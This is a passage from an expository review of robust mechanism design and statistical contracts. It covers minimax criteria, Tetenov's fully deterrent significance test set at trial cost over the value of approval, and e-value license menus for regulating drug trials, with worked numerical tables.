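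*Robust Monopoly Regulation* applies the regret criterion to Baron and Myerson's problem of regulating a monopolist, but assumes the regulator has no prior over demand or the firm's costs. The regulator's regret is the surplus lost because the firm produces the wrong amount, plus a fraction of the firm's profit. This fraction is larger the more the regulator favours consumers over the firm.

### What a little knowledge is worth

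Many principals know something about the distribution but not all of it. Wald's framework can use this partial knowledge by taking the worst case over a restricted set of priors, which Armstrong and colleagues call the Γ-minimax criterion. How much the knowledge helps depends on the criterion. If the seller learns that the value is at least 0.5, its guaranteed revenue rises from 0 to 0.5, but its minimax regret falls only from 0.37 to 0.35, according to a formula in *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (2023). A lower limit below 1/e wouldn't reduce the regret at all.

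A seller who knows only the average value can't guarantee any revenue. *Selling to the Mean* (Kos and Messner, 2015) shows that any average is consistent with a tiny chance of an enormous value and a value of 0 the rest of the time, in which case the seller almost never makes a sale. An upper limit on values rules this out. If values can't exceed 1 and average at least 3/4, the best fixed price is 1/2, which guarantees expected revenue of 0.25. Tossing a coin between 1/3 and 1/2 guarantees slightly more, 25/96 or about 0.26. The best random price has a density proportional to 1/*p* between about 0.38 and 1, and guarantees about 0.38.

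The best rule works for much the same reason as Carroll's linear contract. The seller's expected revenue from a buyer is linear in the buyer's value, for all values above the lowest price. Average revenue then depends only on the average value, which the seller knows, so changing the distribution while keeping that average cannot lower revenue. Carrasco, Farinha Luz and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal selling mechanisms under moment conditions*, extend this to a seller who knows more about the distribution, such as its variance. If the seller knows the first *N* moments (the averages of *v*, *v*² and so on up to *v*^*N*), the buyer's payment follows a polynomial of degree *N*, adjusted so that it is never negative and never falls as the value rises.

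Other principals have a complete model but suspect that it is slightly wrong. A small error can halve a seller's expected revenue, as an example in Carroll's survey shows. A seller thinks the value is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so it charges 2 and expects to earn 4/3. If the middle value is actually slightly below 2, those buyers don't buy and the seller expects to earn only 2/3. *Robust monopoly pricing* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2011) studies a seller that knows only that the true distribution is close to its model. Under both maximin and minimax regret, such a seller charges less than one that trusts its model completely.

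A principal may have a prior over some of an agent's characteristics but not others. In a 2014 procurement model by Daniel Garrett, a government has a prior over a supplier's basic costs but not over how hard it is for the supplier to reduce them. If it knew this, the government would generally offer a long menu of contracts. The menu that performs best in the worst case has only two. One pays a fixed price and lets the supplier keep any savings, and the other reimburses the supplier's costs.

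### Too pessimistic, or too coarse

Worst-case criteria are usually criticised on the grounds that hardly anybody makes decisions that way. Carroll's survey argues that hardly anybody maximises expected utility with a complete prior either, and that real decisions fall somewhere between the two. It adds that a worst-case result can be a useful fact about a contract even if nobody using the contract is trying to maximise a minimum. This is a fair defence of the theory, but a principal choosing a menu still has to decide how much to give up for a guarantee.

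Hartline compares what a seller gives up under three criteria. One is the ratio of the seller's revenue to what it could have earned if it had known the distribution of values.

| Criterion | Lowest revenue | Lowest ratio | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin revenue | 1 | 10% | 9 |
| Maximin ratio | 0.30 | 30% | 7.0 |
| Minimax regret | 0 | 0% | 3.7 |

The maximin price protects the seller when potential earnings are small, and the regret rule does so when potential losses are large. Hartline prefers the ratio criterion for problems that may arise at any scale. Under any of these criteria, the principal still has to judge which losses matter most.

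Maximin can also leave too many options tied. Suppose a government gains 4*q* − *q*²/2 from *q* units of a good, and the supplier's cost per unit is either 1 or 2. The government can guarantee itself at most 2, which it gets by buying 2 units for 4 from either type of supplier. It can also offer a second contract, 3 units for 5, which a low-cost supplier is just willing to take instead. The government then still gets 2 from a high-cost supplier but 2.5 from a low-cost one. Maximin rates the two menus equally, even though the longer one is never worse and sometimes better. Pavan's *Robust Contract Design* shows that procurement problems of this kind have a continuum of worst-case-optimal menus.

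Defenders of the approach have responded by adding a second step. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) ranks menus by a worst-case belief and then breaks ties with further beliefs, which can eliminate menus that another menu dominates. *Robust Procurement* (2025) keeps only the menus with the best guarantee and chooses among them using the principal's best guess at the distribution. Both methods select the longer menu in the small example, where a wrong guess can do little harm. Using the guess alone, the government might buy less than 2 units from a high-cost supplier so that it could pay a low-cost supplier less, but the first step excludes every menu that does this because its guarantee is below 2.

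In all these economic models, the principal learns about the agent only from what the agent chooses, reports or produces. The seller sees whether a buyer accepts its price, but can't test the buyer's value and base the terms on the result. Wald's decision-maker has data about the unknown state, but in that framework nobody has to be persuaded to pay for the experiment.

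## Setting the significance level from the agent's cost and gain (2012 to 2016)

The economist Aleksey Tetenov added this missing decision to Wald's framework. In his model, a company chooses whether to pay for a trial, and the regulator sets the significance level anticipating that choice. This level equals the cost of the trial divided by what approval is worth to the company, so the regulator needs no prior to calculate it. Tetenov presented the result in a 2012 seminar titled *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information*, in a 2014 draft of the same name, and in *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016).

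### Why a 5% level is hard to justify

A standard test maximizes power subject to a cap on the probability of a type I error. Tetenov found this puzzling as a way to make decisions, because someone who dislikes both kinds of error would normally trade one off against the other instead of giving one strict priority. He was also puzzled that the cap ignores the size of the mistake, so approving a drug that is slightly worse than the existing treatment counts the same as approving a dangerous one. Herbert Simon had argued in 1945 that a person who must choose between two options now should take the one the evidence favours, even by a small margin, which amounts to a one-sided test at the 50% level.

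Giving type I errors more weight lowers the significance level. Suppose a wrong approval carries a loss of *K* and a wrong rejection a loss of 1. A test at level α has an expected loss of up to *K*α on bad treatments. Its expected loss is nearly 1 − α on treatments barely better than the status quo, because it approves them only slightly more often than useless ones. The minimax test makes these two losses equal, so α = 1/(*K* + 1). A 5% level therefore requires *K* = 19, and a 1% level requires *K* = 99.

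The weights must be far larger if the loss also grows with the size of the mistake. In *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, Tetenov (2012) studied a planner whose regret is proportional to the difference between the two treatments and is multiplied by *K* for wrong approvals. Equal weights (*K* = 1) lead to a test at the 50% significance level, and *K* = 3 leads to one at the 34% level. A 5% level requires *K* = 102, and a 1% level requires *K* = 970.

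The ratio is so high because the bad treatments most likely to pass do little harm. Under a 5% test with normally distributed results, the expected loss from wrong approvals is highest for a treatment about 0.4 standard errors worse than the status quo. Such a treatment passes 2% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.0082 standard errors. The expected loss from wrong rejections is highest for a treatment about 1.45 standard errors better than the status quo, which fails 58% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.84 standard errors. The two losses are equal only if the planner weights the first 102 times as heavily as the second.

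Even then, the weights only reproduce the usual level and don't explain why anyone should limit the rate of one error before considering the other. Economists still disagree about this. In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) treat a test as a choice between deciding now and collecting more data, so the right level depends on the cost of the next study. If more data is prohibitively expensive, their rule goes back to the 50% test. Tetenov's explanation also relies on the cost of data, but in his model the company pays that cost and can choose not to run the study.

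### The entry decision

Tetenov starts from the same pass-or-fail approval as the $10 million trial, with a company that knows its type θ and can pay *c* for a trial. Approval is worth *b* to the company and *v*(θ) to the regulator, and *v*(θ) is negative for null types. The regulator gets zero if there is no trial or if it rejects the treatment. In the language of statistical contracts, *c* is the cost *C* and *b* is the reward cap *R*. (In the earlier comparison of a 5% and a 0.5% test, *b* stood for the regulator's benefit, which is now part of *v*.)

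Let *A*(θ) be the probability that a treatment of type θ passes. A risk-neutral company runs the trial if *b* × *A*(θ) exceeds *c*, so the regulator's expected payoff is

*v*(θ) × *A*(θ) if *A*(θ) > *c*/*b*, and 0 if *A*(θ) < *c*/*b*.

Tetenov's central result is that any test with *A*(θ) below *c*/*b* for every null type is minimax for the regulator, or maximin optimal when the payoffs are gains, as here. Under such a test no null agent enters, so the regulator gets zero from each of them. It gets at least zero from a non-null agent, whether or not the agent enters, so its lowest payoff is zero. No rule can guarantee more than zero, because the regulator gets at most zero from a null agent, when the agent stays out or fails the test.

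Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, restate the result with its converse. If a null type passes with a probability above *c*/*b*, it enters and the regulator expects a loss, so rejecting everything would have a better worst case. A test is therefore maximin optimal only if no null type passes with a probability above *c*/*b*. When the probability is exactly *c*/*b*, Viviano and colleagues assume, much as Ramdas does, that the agent does what suits the regulator.

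Now suppose the trial takes place whatever the regulator's rule, as in Wald's game against nature. The regulator's payoff from a null type is then *v*(θ) × *A*(θ), which is negative unless *A*(θ) is zero. With normally distributed results, any type can produce any outcome, so *A*(θ) is zero only if the regulator rejects every treatment whatever its trial shows. A 1% test is therefore no longer maximin optimal, and neither is a test that passes one useless treatment in a million.

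Leonard Savage called the maximin criterion "ultrapessimistic" in 1951, and *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) repeats the complaint that a maximin decision-maker ignores the trial data. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that keeping the status quo without looking at the data can also be maximin optimal when the data leave part of the treatment's effect undetermined. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) considers two treatments whose effects are both unknown. A maximin planner always picks the one with the better worst case, because any rule that sometimes picks the other can do worse.

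The company's entry decision lets the regulator avoid a loss without rejecting everything. When bad treatments arise naturally at no cost, any chance of approving them is harmful. But a company has to pay *c* first, which isn't worthwhile if its chance of winning *b* is below *c*/*b*. In the $10 million trial, this threshold is 10% for the smaller prize and 1% for the larger one. If trials were free, it would be zero and the regulator would again have to reject everything.

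The type I error has priority because it determines whether null agents enter at all, and the regulator can seek power only among tests that keep them out. The amount of harm a bad treatment would do doesn't matter because nobody submits one under these tests.

### Choosing among the tests that deter

The maximin criterion alone doesn't select a useful test, because rejecting everything guarantees zero, as does a 0.1% test when *c*/*b* is 1%. Tetenov therefore also requires the rule to be admissible, meaning that no other rule is at least as good for every type and better for some.

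To find the admissible rule he measures quality by its value to the regulator, so that *v*(θ) = θ and the null types are those below zero. He also assumes that the data have the monotone likelihood ratio property. If *f*(*x*; θ) is the density of result *x* for type θ, this means that for any two types θ₁ > θ₂ the ratio

*f*(*x*; θ₁) / *f*(*x*; θ₂)

never falls as *x* rises. A higher result then always favours the better type at least as much as a lower result does. Normally distributed results with a known standard error σ have this property.

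Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin proved in 1956 that under this property, a decision-maker needs to consider only simple cutoffs, because for any other rule, some cutoff passes good types at least as often and bad types no more often. Switching to that cutoff helps Tetenov's regulator in a second way, by making good types more willing to enter and bad types less willing.

This leaves only the height of the cutoff. Suppose it is set so that a type of exactly zero passes with probability *c*/*b*. Every type below zero passes less often and stays out, while every type above zero passes more often and enters. A higher cutoff gains nothing from the bad types, who were staying out anyway, and makes good types fail more often or not apply. A lower cutoff attracts some types just below zero, so its worst payoff is negative. The one-sided test of size *c*/*b* is therefore the only admissible maximin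 rule. With normal data it approves the treatment if the estimated effect exceeds

σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − *c*/*b*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors. (The 2014 draft omits the "1 −", which reverses the sign.) The cutoff is 2.33 standard errors if *c*/*b* is 1%, and 1.28 if it is 10%. If approval is worth more to companies with better treatments, *b* in the formula is the value of approval for a treatment of type zero.

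The table shows the regulator's expected payoff from each type under three tests, when the trial costs $10 million and the prize is $1 billion. Types and payoffs are both in standard errors.

| Type of treatment | 5% test | 1% test (*c*/*b*) | 0.1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0, stays out | 0, stays out | 0, stays out |
| −0.5 | −0.008 | 0, stays out | 0, stays out |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.017 | 0, stays out |
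| 2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.28 |

If the trial costs more than half of what approval is worth, the cutoff is below zero, and the regulator approves some treatments that did slightly worse than the status quo in their trials. A test meant to find the better treatment would not do this. In the lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) calls the rule the "fully deterrent test" and explains that it gives companies a reason to act on what they already know about their treatments. He estimates that an average late-stage drug trial costs about 15% of what approval is worth (*c*/*b*).

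Since only good treatments reach the trial, even the treatments that fail are good. The regulator must reject them anyway, because if companies expected it to relent, they would submit bad treatments too. The result therefore depends on whether the regulator can commit to its rule in advance.

### How plentiful bad ideas have to be

In the table, the 5% test loses 0.008 on a treatment of type −0.5 and gains 0.53 more than the 1% test on a treatment of type 2. If these were the only two types, the 5% test would do better on average as long as there were fewer than about 67 bad treatments for each good one. A regulator with a prior might well prefer the 5% test.

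Tetenov proves that a Bayesian regulator always chooses a lower cutoff than the fully deterrent one if it believes that any good ideas exist. Let θ̄(*T*) be the lowest type that enters when the cutoff is *T*, and *q* the density of types. The regulator's expected payoff is

∫ θ *A*_T(θ) *q*(θ) dθ, taken over all types above θ̄(*T*).

At the fully deterrent cutoff, θ̄ is zero. Lowering the cutoff slightly brings in types just below zero, and the regulator loses almost nothing by approving them. It also makes every good treatment more likely to pass. For a small enough step, the gain outweighs the loss, so the fully deterrent cutoff is too strict for this regulator.

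The difference disappears as the share of nulls approaches 1. Any fixed cutoff below the fully deterrent one attracts a range of bad types, and the regulator's average loss per null agent doesn't shrink as null agents become more common. Meanwhile, the total gain from good types falls because there are fewer of them. The regulator's total payoff eventually becomes negative, while the fully deterrent test still yields a positive payoff. The Bayesian cutoff must therefore eventually exceed any such fixed cutoff, so it converges to the fully deterrent one.

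The convergence can be slow. Suppose again that *c*/*b* is 1%, and that bad treatments are spread evenly between −1 and 0 standard errors and good ones between 0 and 2. The Bayesian regulator's best significance level is as follows.

| Bad treatments per good one | Best level |
|---|---|
| 20 | 5% |
| 39 | 3% |
| 75 | 2% |
| 143 | 1.5% |
| 670 | 1.1% |

Tetenov argues that such lopsided ratios are realistic. Anyone could think up thousands of education reforms without merit, and could test them if doing so were profitable on average. Good ideas are scarce, and he quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that useful combinations are "an infinitely small minority". He adds that the relevant distribution is of potential proposals, which is hard to observe because where regulators already use hypothesis tests, the ideas those tests deter never appear in the record. A regulator that estimated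 its prior from past applications would therefore miss the agents that a looser test would attract.

The last point is a strong reason to distrust a prior, but it doesn't show that the supply of bad ideas is unlimited. How bad they are also matters. Terrible ideas are easy to produce, but even a fairly loose test deters them. Tetenov's limit result assumes that some bad ideas are only slightly bad. If every bad treatment were at least one standard error worse than the status quo, the regulator could lower its cutoff from 2.33 to 1.33 standard errors, a test at the 9% level, without attracting any of them, however many there were.

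### Companies that are unsure of their treatment

So far the company has known θ exactly. Tetenov also considers companies that have only a probability distribution over θ, which the regulator doesn't know but would accept as reasonable if it did. Such a company might enter because its treatment has a small chance of being excellent, even though the regulator would lose from it on average.

With normal data and a fixed *b*, this can't happen under the fully deterrent test. Compare the company's expected profit at a known θ, *b* × *A*(θ) − *c*, with the regulator's payoff, θ × *A*(θ). Both are zero at θ = 0. Tetenov shows that there is a positive constant *k* such that, for every θ,

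*b* × *A*(θ) − *c* ≤ *k* × θ × *A*(θ).

The inequality still holds after averaging both sides over the company's beliefs. If the regulator's average payoff is negative, the company's average profit must be negative too, so it stays out. The test therefore remains maximin optimal and admissible. The proof requires that each further improvement in quality raises the chance of passing by the same percentage as the one before or less, which is true of normal data. The proof also works if *b* rises with θ at a constant or decreasing rate, and if companies may decide after the trial not to seek approval.

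The guarantee can fail when *b* rises faster, as in the following example. Suppose approval is worth 0 for a treatment of type −1, 1 for type 0 and 10 for type 1. The trial costs 0.5 and its result has a standard error of 1, so the fully deterrent test has a level of 50% and the regulator approves any treatment with a positive result. A company believes that its treatment is of type −1 with probability 90% and of type 1 with probability 10%. The good type would pass 84% of the time, so the company expects to earn 0.84 and make a profit of 0.34. The regulator expects to lose 0.06, because the bad type passes 16% of the time and is nine times as likely. The guarantee may therefore fail in markets where the best products earn far more than adequate ones, a problem that also arises in later work on unsure agents.

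### Companies that choose the trial

Companies usually have some say in the size of their trials. If the regulator can verify a trial's cost, it can still deter every null agent by setting the level at *c*/*b* for whichever trial the company picks. With a $1 billion prize, doubling the sample and raising the cost from $10 million to $20 million loosens the test from 1% to 2% and reduces the standard error by about 30%. A treatment that beats the status quo by two of the original standard errors passes the small trial 37% of the time and the large one 78% of the time, so the company will pay for the larger trial. Repeating the same trial doesn't help a null agent, because every attempt loses money on average, but a company with a good treatment may want to try again after a failure.

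It is less clear that this rule is the best available. Tetenov gives an example in which companies know their type exactly and approval is worth more to those with better treatments. The regulator can then ignore the data and approve any company that spends exactly what approval would be worth for a treatment of type zero. Only companies with good treatments will spend that much, and all of them gain approval. This makes statistical evidence unnecessary, but only because the regulator in this model places no value on the money companies spend. In the drug example, each company would have to spend $1 billion on its trial.

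This scheme relies on companies being certain of their type. Tetenov considers companies that may hold any beliefs about their type and can choose between a cheap trial and a more precise one that costs more, but less than half of *b*. He proves that testing each trial at its own *c*/*b* is admissible when the data are normal and *b* is fixed, but leaves the general case open in his 2017 slides. A regulator might do better by being stricter with some designs to steer companies towards others, or by accepting less precise trials so that more good companies can afford to enter. In Hossain and colleagues' model, where companies also choose the size of their trials, a looser significance level can even reduce the chance of passing.

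Viviano and colleagues extend the rule to a trial that tests several treatments at once. If each approval is worth *b*, a company whose treatments are all harmful stays out as long as its expected number of approvals is at most *c*/*b*. With *J* treatments tested at the same level, the highest level that keeps the company out is *c*/(*bJ*). If the trial costs the same regardless of *J*, the level must be divided by *J*, which is the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. If the cost rises in proportion to *J*, no correction is necessary. The need for a correction in this model therefore depends on how the cost changes with the number of treatments, whereas the usual argument for one is that more tests produce more false positives.

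## Menus of rewards built from e-values (2022)

To set Tetenov's significance level, the regulator has to know what approval is worth to the company. If asked, the company has an incentive to understate this value, because a lower value leads to a looser test. Bates and colleagues solve this problem by setting the value in the contract. The regulator limits what a successful company may earn, and the company chooses before the trial how this limit will depend on the results.

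### The contract and the principal's utility

An agent that takes part picks one license function *f* from the menu, pays *C* for a trial and may then earn at most *f*(*Z*). Besides pass-or-fail approval, the menu can include functions that rise gradually, so that a company with stronger results may sell more of its drug. (Bates and colleagues also give a version with several rounds of trials.)

Write *u*(θ, *L*) for the principal's utility when an agent of type θ receives a license worth *L*. Bates and colleagues place two conditions on *u*. If θ is non-null, *u* is never negative and never falls as *L* rises. If θ is null, *u* is never positive and never rises with *L*. Very different regulators meet these conditions. One may care only about whether a drug reaches the market, and another about how many people take it. They may also disagree about whether a useless drug does as much harm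 as an effective drug does good, or a thousand times as much. The conditions do exclude a regulator that wants doctors to use an effective new antibiotic sparingly to slow the spread of resistance, because that regulator's utility would fall as the license grew.

### Licenses as bets

A license function keeps null agents out if it offers them a bet that they can't expect to win. Statisticians study such bets under the name of e-values. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe a forecaster who claims that the null hypothesis is true and a sceptic who doubts it. The sceptic pays the forecaster a dollar and proposes a function *e*, and the forecaster promises to pay back *e*(*Z*) dollars once both have seen the data. A forecaster who believes the null hypothesis will accept if this payment averages no more than a dollar under it. An e-value is therefore a nonnegative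 function of the data with

E_θ[*e*(*Z*)] ≤ 1 for every null type θ.

A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, such a bet pays at most one dollar on average, so it can pay 20 dollars or more at most 5% of the time.

In a statistical contract, the agent takes the sceptic's side of the bet. It pays *C* instead of a dollar and gets back *f*(*Z*). A menu is incentive-aligned if no null agent can expect a profit from it, which means that E_θ[*f*(*Z*)] − *C* ≤ 0 for every null θ and every *f* on the menu. Dividing by *C* gives

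E_θ[*f*(*Z*)/*C*] ≤ 1.

Since *f* is never negative, this is the definition of an e-value. A menu is therefore incentive-aligned exactly when *f*/*C* is an e-value for every *f* on it.

Suppose the trial costs $10 million, and its result *Z* is normally distributed with mean θ and variance 1. Drugs with θ ≤ 0 are null. One possible license function is

*f*(*Z*) = *C* × exp(2*Z* − 2).

The factor exp(2*Z* − 2) is a likelihood ratio, the density of the result *Z* for a drug of type 2 divided by its density for a drug of type 0. Such a ratio averages 1 when the drug is of type 0, so it is an e-value for that type. For a drug of any type θ, this factor averages exp(2θ), which is below 1 when θ is negative.

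| Type of drug, θ | Average license | Chance that the license exceeds the cost |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | $1.4 million | 2% |
| 0 | $10 million | 16% |
| 1 | $74 million | 50% |
| 2 | $546 million | 84% |

A drug of type 0 only breaks even on average. The company gets back less than it paid 84% of the time, but has a small chance of a very large license.

These averages assume that the company can use the whole license. If the drug can earn at most $1 billion, any license above that amount is worth only $1 billion. The average for a drug of type 2 then falls from $546 million to about $229 million. For a drug of type 0 it falls to about $9.5 million, so the company expects to lose half a million dollars. Because a limited market can only lower the value of a license, it can never make an incentive-aligned contract attractive to a null agent.

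A regulator might prefer to base the license on the p-value, *P*, which companies already report. Ramdas and Wang warn against a license of *C*/*P* because, when the drug does nothing, *P* can be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the average of 1/*P* infinite. A license of *C*/(2√*P*) is safe because its average in the same case is exactly *C*. Under this contract, a company with a p-value of 0.25 recovers its costs, and one with a p-value of 0.01 may earn five times its costs.

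Ramdas and Wang explain the problem with 1/*P* in terms of bets. For any number *r* chosen in advance, a bet that costs a dollar and pays 1/*r* dollars if *P* ≤ *r* is either fair or favours the forecaster. But 1/*P* is what the sceptic would have won by choosing the best *r* after seeing the result. A regulator that offered *C*/*P* would be paying every company as if it had chosen *r* that way.

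### Why keeping null agents out is maximin optimal

Tetenov showed that a pass-or-fail test that keeps out every null agent gives the regulator the best possible guarantee. Bates and colleagues extend this to menus of any license functions, proving that a menu is maximin optimal if and only if it is incentive-aligned.

Like Tetenov's test, an incentive-aligned menu guarantees the principal a payoff of at least zero, because null agents stay out and non-null agents never do harm. No menu can guarantee more, because every agent might be null.

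If the menu isn't incentive-aligned, some null type expects a profit from at least one license function, so it enters. Its average license is larger than *C*, so it has some chance of getting a license worth more than zero. If every such license does harm, the principal's expected utility from this type is negative. In a population made up only of this type, the menu does worse than the guarantee of zero, so it is not maximin optimal.

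A critic might reply that no real population consists entirely of null agents. Bates and colleagues therefore also consider populations that are nearly all null. Suppose that under some menu the principal loses ℓ on average from each agent of one null type, and gains at most *G* on average from each non-null agent. If a fraction π0 of the population is of this null type and everyone else is non-null, the principal's expected utility is at most

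(1 − π0)*G* − π0ℓ.

This is negative when π0 is above *G*/(*G* + ℓ). An incentive-aligned menu never yields less than zero, so it does better in all of these populations.

The value of π0 above which a test is worse than approving nothing depends on how harmful the null agents are. The 5% test with a $1 billion prize, for example, passes 80% of effective drugs. If an approved useless drug does as much harm as an approved effective drug does good, *G* is 0.8 and ℓ is 0.05, and the test is worse than approving nothing once more than 94% of potential drugs are useless. If the harm is ten times as large as the benefit, the threshold falls to 62%. Confidence that π0 is well below the threshold would be a reason to let some null agents in, but a principal without a prior can't have that confidence.

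The guarantee does not indicate how much good the menu does. Chugg and colleagues call these contracts null-deterring and describe the guarantee as asymmetric because it puts the principal's protection before the agent's interests. An empty menu is also maximin optimal, as is rejecting every drug in Tetenov's model. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the maximin criterion is coarse and use a further argument to choose among the menus that satisfy it.

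### The menu of all e-values

The principal can offer every license function *f* for which *f*/*C* is an e-value. This is the largest incentive-aligned menu, since any other function would attract some null type. Ramdas and Wang recommend it to a regulator that wants companies with effective drugs to take part.

Non-null agents are no worse off with the full menu than with a smaller incentive-aligned one, because the full menu includes every contract on the smaller one. Those that would enter under the smaller menu still enter, and those that found nothing profitable on it may now enter too. Null agents stay out under both menus.

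It is less obvious that the principal gains too. A non-null agent picks the license function with the highest average license, and the principal might have preferred a different choice. Bates and colleagues rule out this conflict by assuming that the principal's utility from non-null agents is affine in the license, meaning that

*u*(θ, *L*) = *a*(θ) + *b*(θ) × *L*,

where neither *a*(θ) nor *b*(θ) is negative. The principal's average utility then depends only on the average license, and it never falls as that average rises. The agent's favourite contract is therefore also the best one for the principal. This holds for every non-null type, so the full menu is at least as good as any other incentive-aligned menu under every type distribution, and the principal can choose it without a prior.

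The assumption matters most when a regulator wants patients to have a drug but doesn't mind how much the company earns. Suppose a $100 million license is enough for the drug to reach everyone who needs it, and anything beyond that is only extra profit. The regulator's utility then satisfies the two shape conditions but isn't affine. Consider a company with a drug of type 2 that could earn up to $1 billion. From the full menu it would choose a 1% test with a $1 billion prize, which it passes 37% of the time. If the regulator offered nothing above $100 million, it could use a 10% test and still keep null agents out. The company would then pass 76% of the time and still expect to earn $66 million after paying for the trial.

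By capping profits at a tenth of the market, this regulator would make the drug available about twice as often. The example leaves out the cost of developing the drug, which the capped profits might not cover. Still, a regulator whose utility isn't affine may want to remove some e-values from the menu, and it would need to know something about its utility to decide which.

### What a good company chooses

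Without a limit on profits, a company with an effective drug would have no best contract on the full menu. In the example above, the company could replace exp(2*Z* − 2) with exp(*mZ* − *m*²/2) for any positive *m*. As Ramdas points out, the average of this e-value is exp(*m*θ), so every company with a positive θ prefers a larger *m*. For a drug of type 2, raising *m* from 2 to 4 increases the average license from $546 million to almost $30 billion. Most of that average comes from rare results that would entitle the company to more than any market could supply.

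The reward cap *R*, the most the company could ever earn from its drug, makes the problem well defined. The company has no use for a license above *R*, so it can restrict itself to functions between 0 and *R*. Write φ(*Z*) = *f*(*Z*)/*R*, which lies between 0 and 1. The company of type θ then wants to

maximise E_θ[φ(*Z*)], subject to E_0[φ(*Z*)] ≤ *C*/*R*,

where E_0 is the average for a null drug. If φ is the probability of passing a test, this is the textbook problem of finding the most powerful test with a type I error of at most *C*/*R*.

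Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved it in 1933, and their solution is easiest to follow as a budgeting problem. The company has to decide how much license to claim for each possible result *z*. Each dollar claimed at *z* uses up the budget in proportion to *p*_0(*z*), the density of that result for a null drug. It adds to the company's average license in proportion to *p*_θ(*z*), the density for its own drug. The company should therefore start with the results that have the highest ratio

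*p*_θ(*z*) / *p*_0(*z*)

and claim the full *R* for each of them. It then moves on to lower ratios until the budget runs out, and claims nothing for the rest. (If single results have positive probability, it may have to claim part of *R* for the last one.)

The best contract for a risk-neutral company is thus an all-or-nothing prize of *R* for passing a likelihood ratio test with a type I error of *C*/*R*, although the menu also includes rewards that rise gradually with the evidence. With a $1 billion market, a company with a drug of type 2 earns $372 million on average from the all-or-nothing contract, compared with $229 million from the gradual reward *C* × exp(2*Z* − 2). A company that dislikes risk may prefer a more gradual reward.

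With normal data and a single measure of quality, the likelihood ratio rises with *Z* for every positive θ. All companies with effective drugs and the same *C* and *R* therefore choose for themselves the fully deterrent test that Tetenov derived as the rule a regulator should impose. The contract is also safe when there are many null types, because drugs with a negative θ pass even less often than a drug of type 0.

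The choice of test matters more when a drug can work in several ways. Suppose a trial measures a drug's effects on heart attacks and strokes, giving two independent results, each with variance 1. The drug is null if it improves neither. A company knows that its drug has an effect of 2 on heart attacks and none on strokes, and *C*/*R* is 1%. It can choose a contract that depends only on heart attacks and pass 37% of the time. A regulator that had to set one test for all companies could average the two results, which would cut this company's chance to 18%, or test each result at the 0.5% level, which would cut it to 29%.

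The regulator doesn't need to know which effect a drug is supposed to have, because the null distribution alone determines whether a contract is safe. A company that knows the effect can design its test to detect it. If the company designs the test for the wrong effect, it is less likely to recover the cost of its trial, but the regulator's protection against null drugs doesn't change.

### A market of unknown size

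The full menu also removes the need to know *R*. A company can declare any market size *R*′ and receive a test at level *C*/*R*′, with a license to earn *R*′ if the drug passes. The table shows the results for a true market of $1 billion and a trial that costs $10 million.

| Declared market, *R*′ | Significance level | Average earnings, θ = 0 | Average earnings, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | $10 million | $76 million |
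| $200 million | 5% | $10 million | $128 million |
| $500 million | 2% | $10 million | $239 million |
| $1 billion | 1% | $10 million | $372 million |
| $2 billion | 0.5% | $5 million | $282 million |

A company with a useless drug can expect at best to break even, whatever market size it declares. A company with an effective drug does best by declaring the true size. Declaring a smaller market would help it pass more often, but the lower cap on its earnings would outweigh that benefit. If it declares a larger one, it faces a stricter test for a license it can't fully use. Companies in large and small markets therefore choose suitable tests themselves, and the regulator doesn't have to estimate their sales.

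Bates and colleagues compare the menu with a fixed 5% test at two market sizes, *R*/*C* = 5 and *R*/*C* = 50. With a $10 million trial, these are markets of $50 million and $500 million. The comparison below assumes normally distributed results.

| Market and rule | Significance level | Types that enter | Chance of passing, θ = 1 | Chance of passing, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R*/*C* = 5, fixed test | 5% | above 0.80 | 26% | 64% |
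| *R*/*C* = 5, menu | 20% | above 0 | 56% | 88% |
| *R*/*C* = 50, fixed test | 5% | above −0.41 | 26% | 64% |
| *R*/*C* = 50, menu | 2% | above 0 | 15% | 48% |

In the small market, the fixed test is much stricter than it has to be, since a company with a useless drug would recover only a quarter of its costs on average. Companies with modestly effective drugs also stay out, and those with better drugs fail more often than necessary. The menu's 20% test also keeps useless drugs out, so in this market the regulator can only gain by switching to the menu.

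In the large market, the fixed test is too loose to deter null agents. A company with a useless drug expects to receive $25 million from a trial that costs $10 million, and even some drugs that are worse than the existing treatment are profitable to submit. The menu deters all of these companies, but it also lowers the chance that a drug of type 2 passes from 64% to 48%.

### How null agents could still get in

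The regulator can do without an estimate of *R* only if it can enforce the limit on profits. Suppose a company with a useless drug declares a market of $20 million and so faces a test that the drug has a 50% chance of passing. This is harmless as long as the company can earn no more than $20 million from passing. If it can go on to sell $1 billion worth of the drug, its expected earnings are $500 million.

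Bates and colleagues concede that the FDA doesn't limit profits in this way. A regulator that can't limit profits has to estimate the market and set the test accordingly, as in Tetenov's model. Other principals may have more control. Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts*, give the example of a digital platform that decides how much traffic to send to an advertisement or an app. Such a platform can limit the reward directly by limiting the traffic.

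The regulator also has to know *C*, and Bates and colleagues list uncertain trial costs among the contract's limitations. If the regulator overestimates the cost, a company with a useless drug can expect to profit by up to the amount of the overestimate. The relevant cost is what the company itself pays, so a public grant that covers half the trial has the same effect as an overestimate unless the regulator accounts for it.

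The regulator can protect itself by using a lower bound on the cost, but this makes the test stricter. With a $1 billion market and a true cost of $10 million, a lower bound of $5 million means a 0.5% test instead of a 1% test. A drug of type 2 then passes 28% of the time instead of 37%, and companies with drugs of type between 0 and 0.25 no longer find the trial worthwhile.

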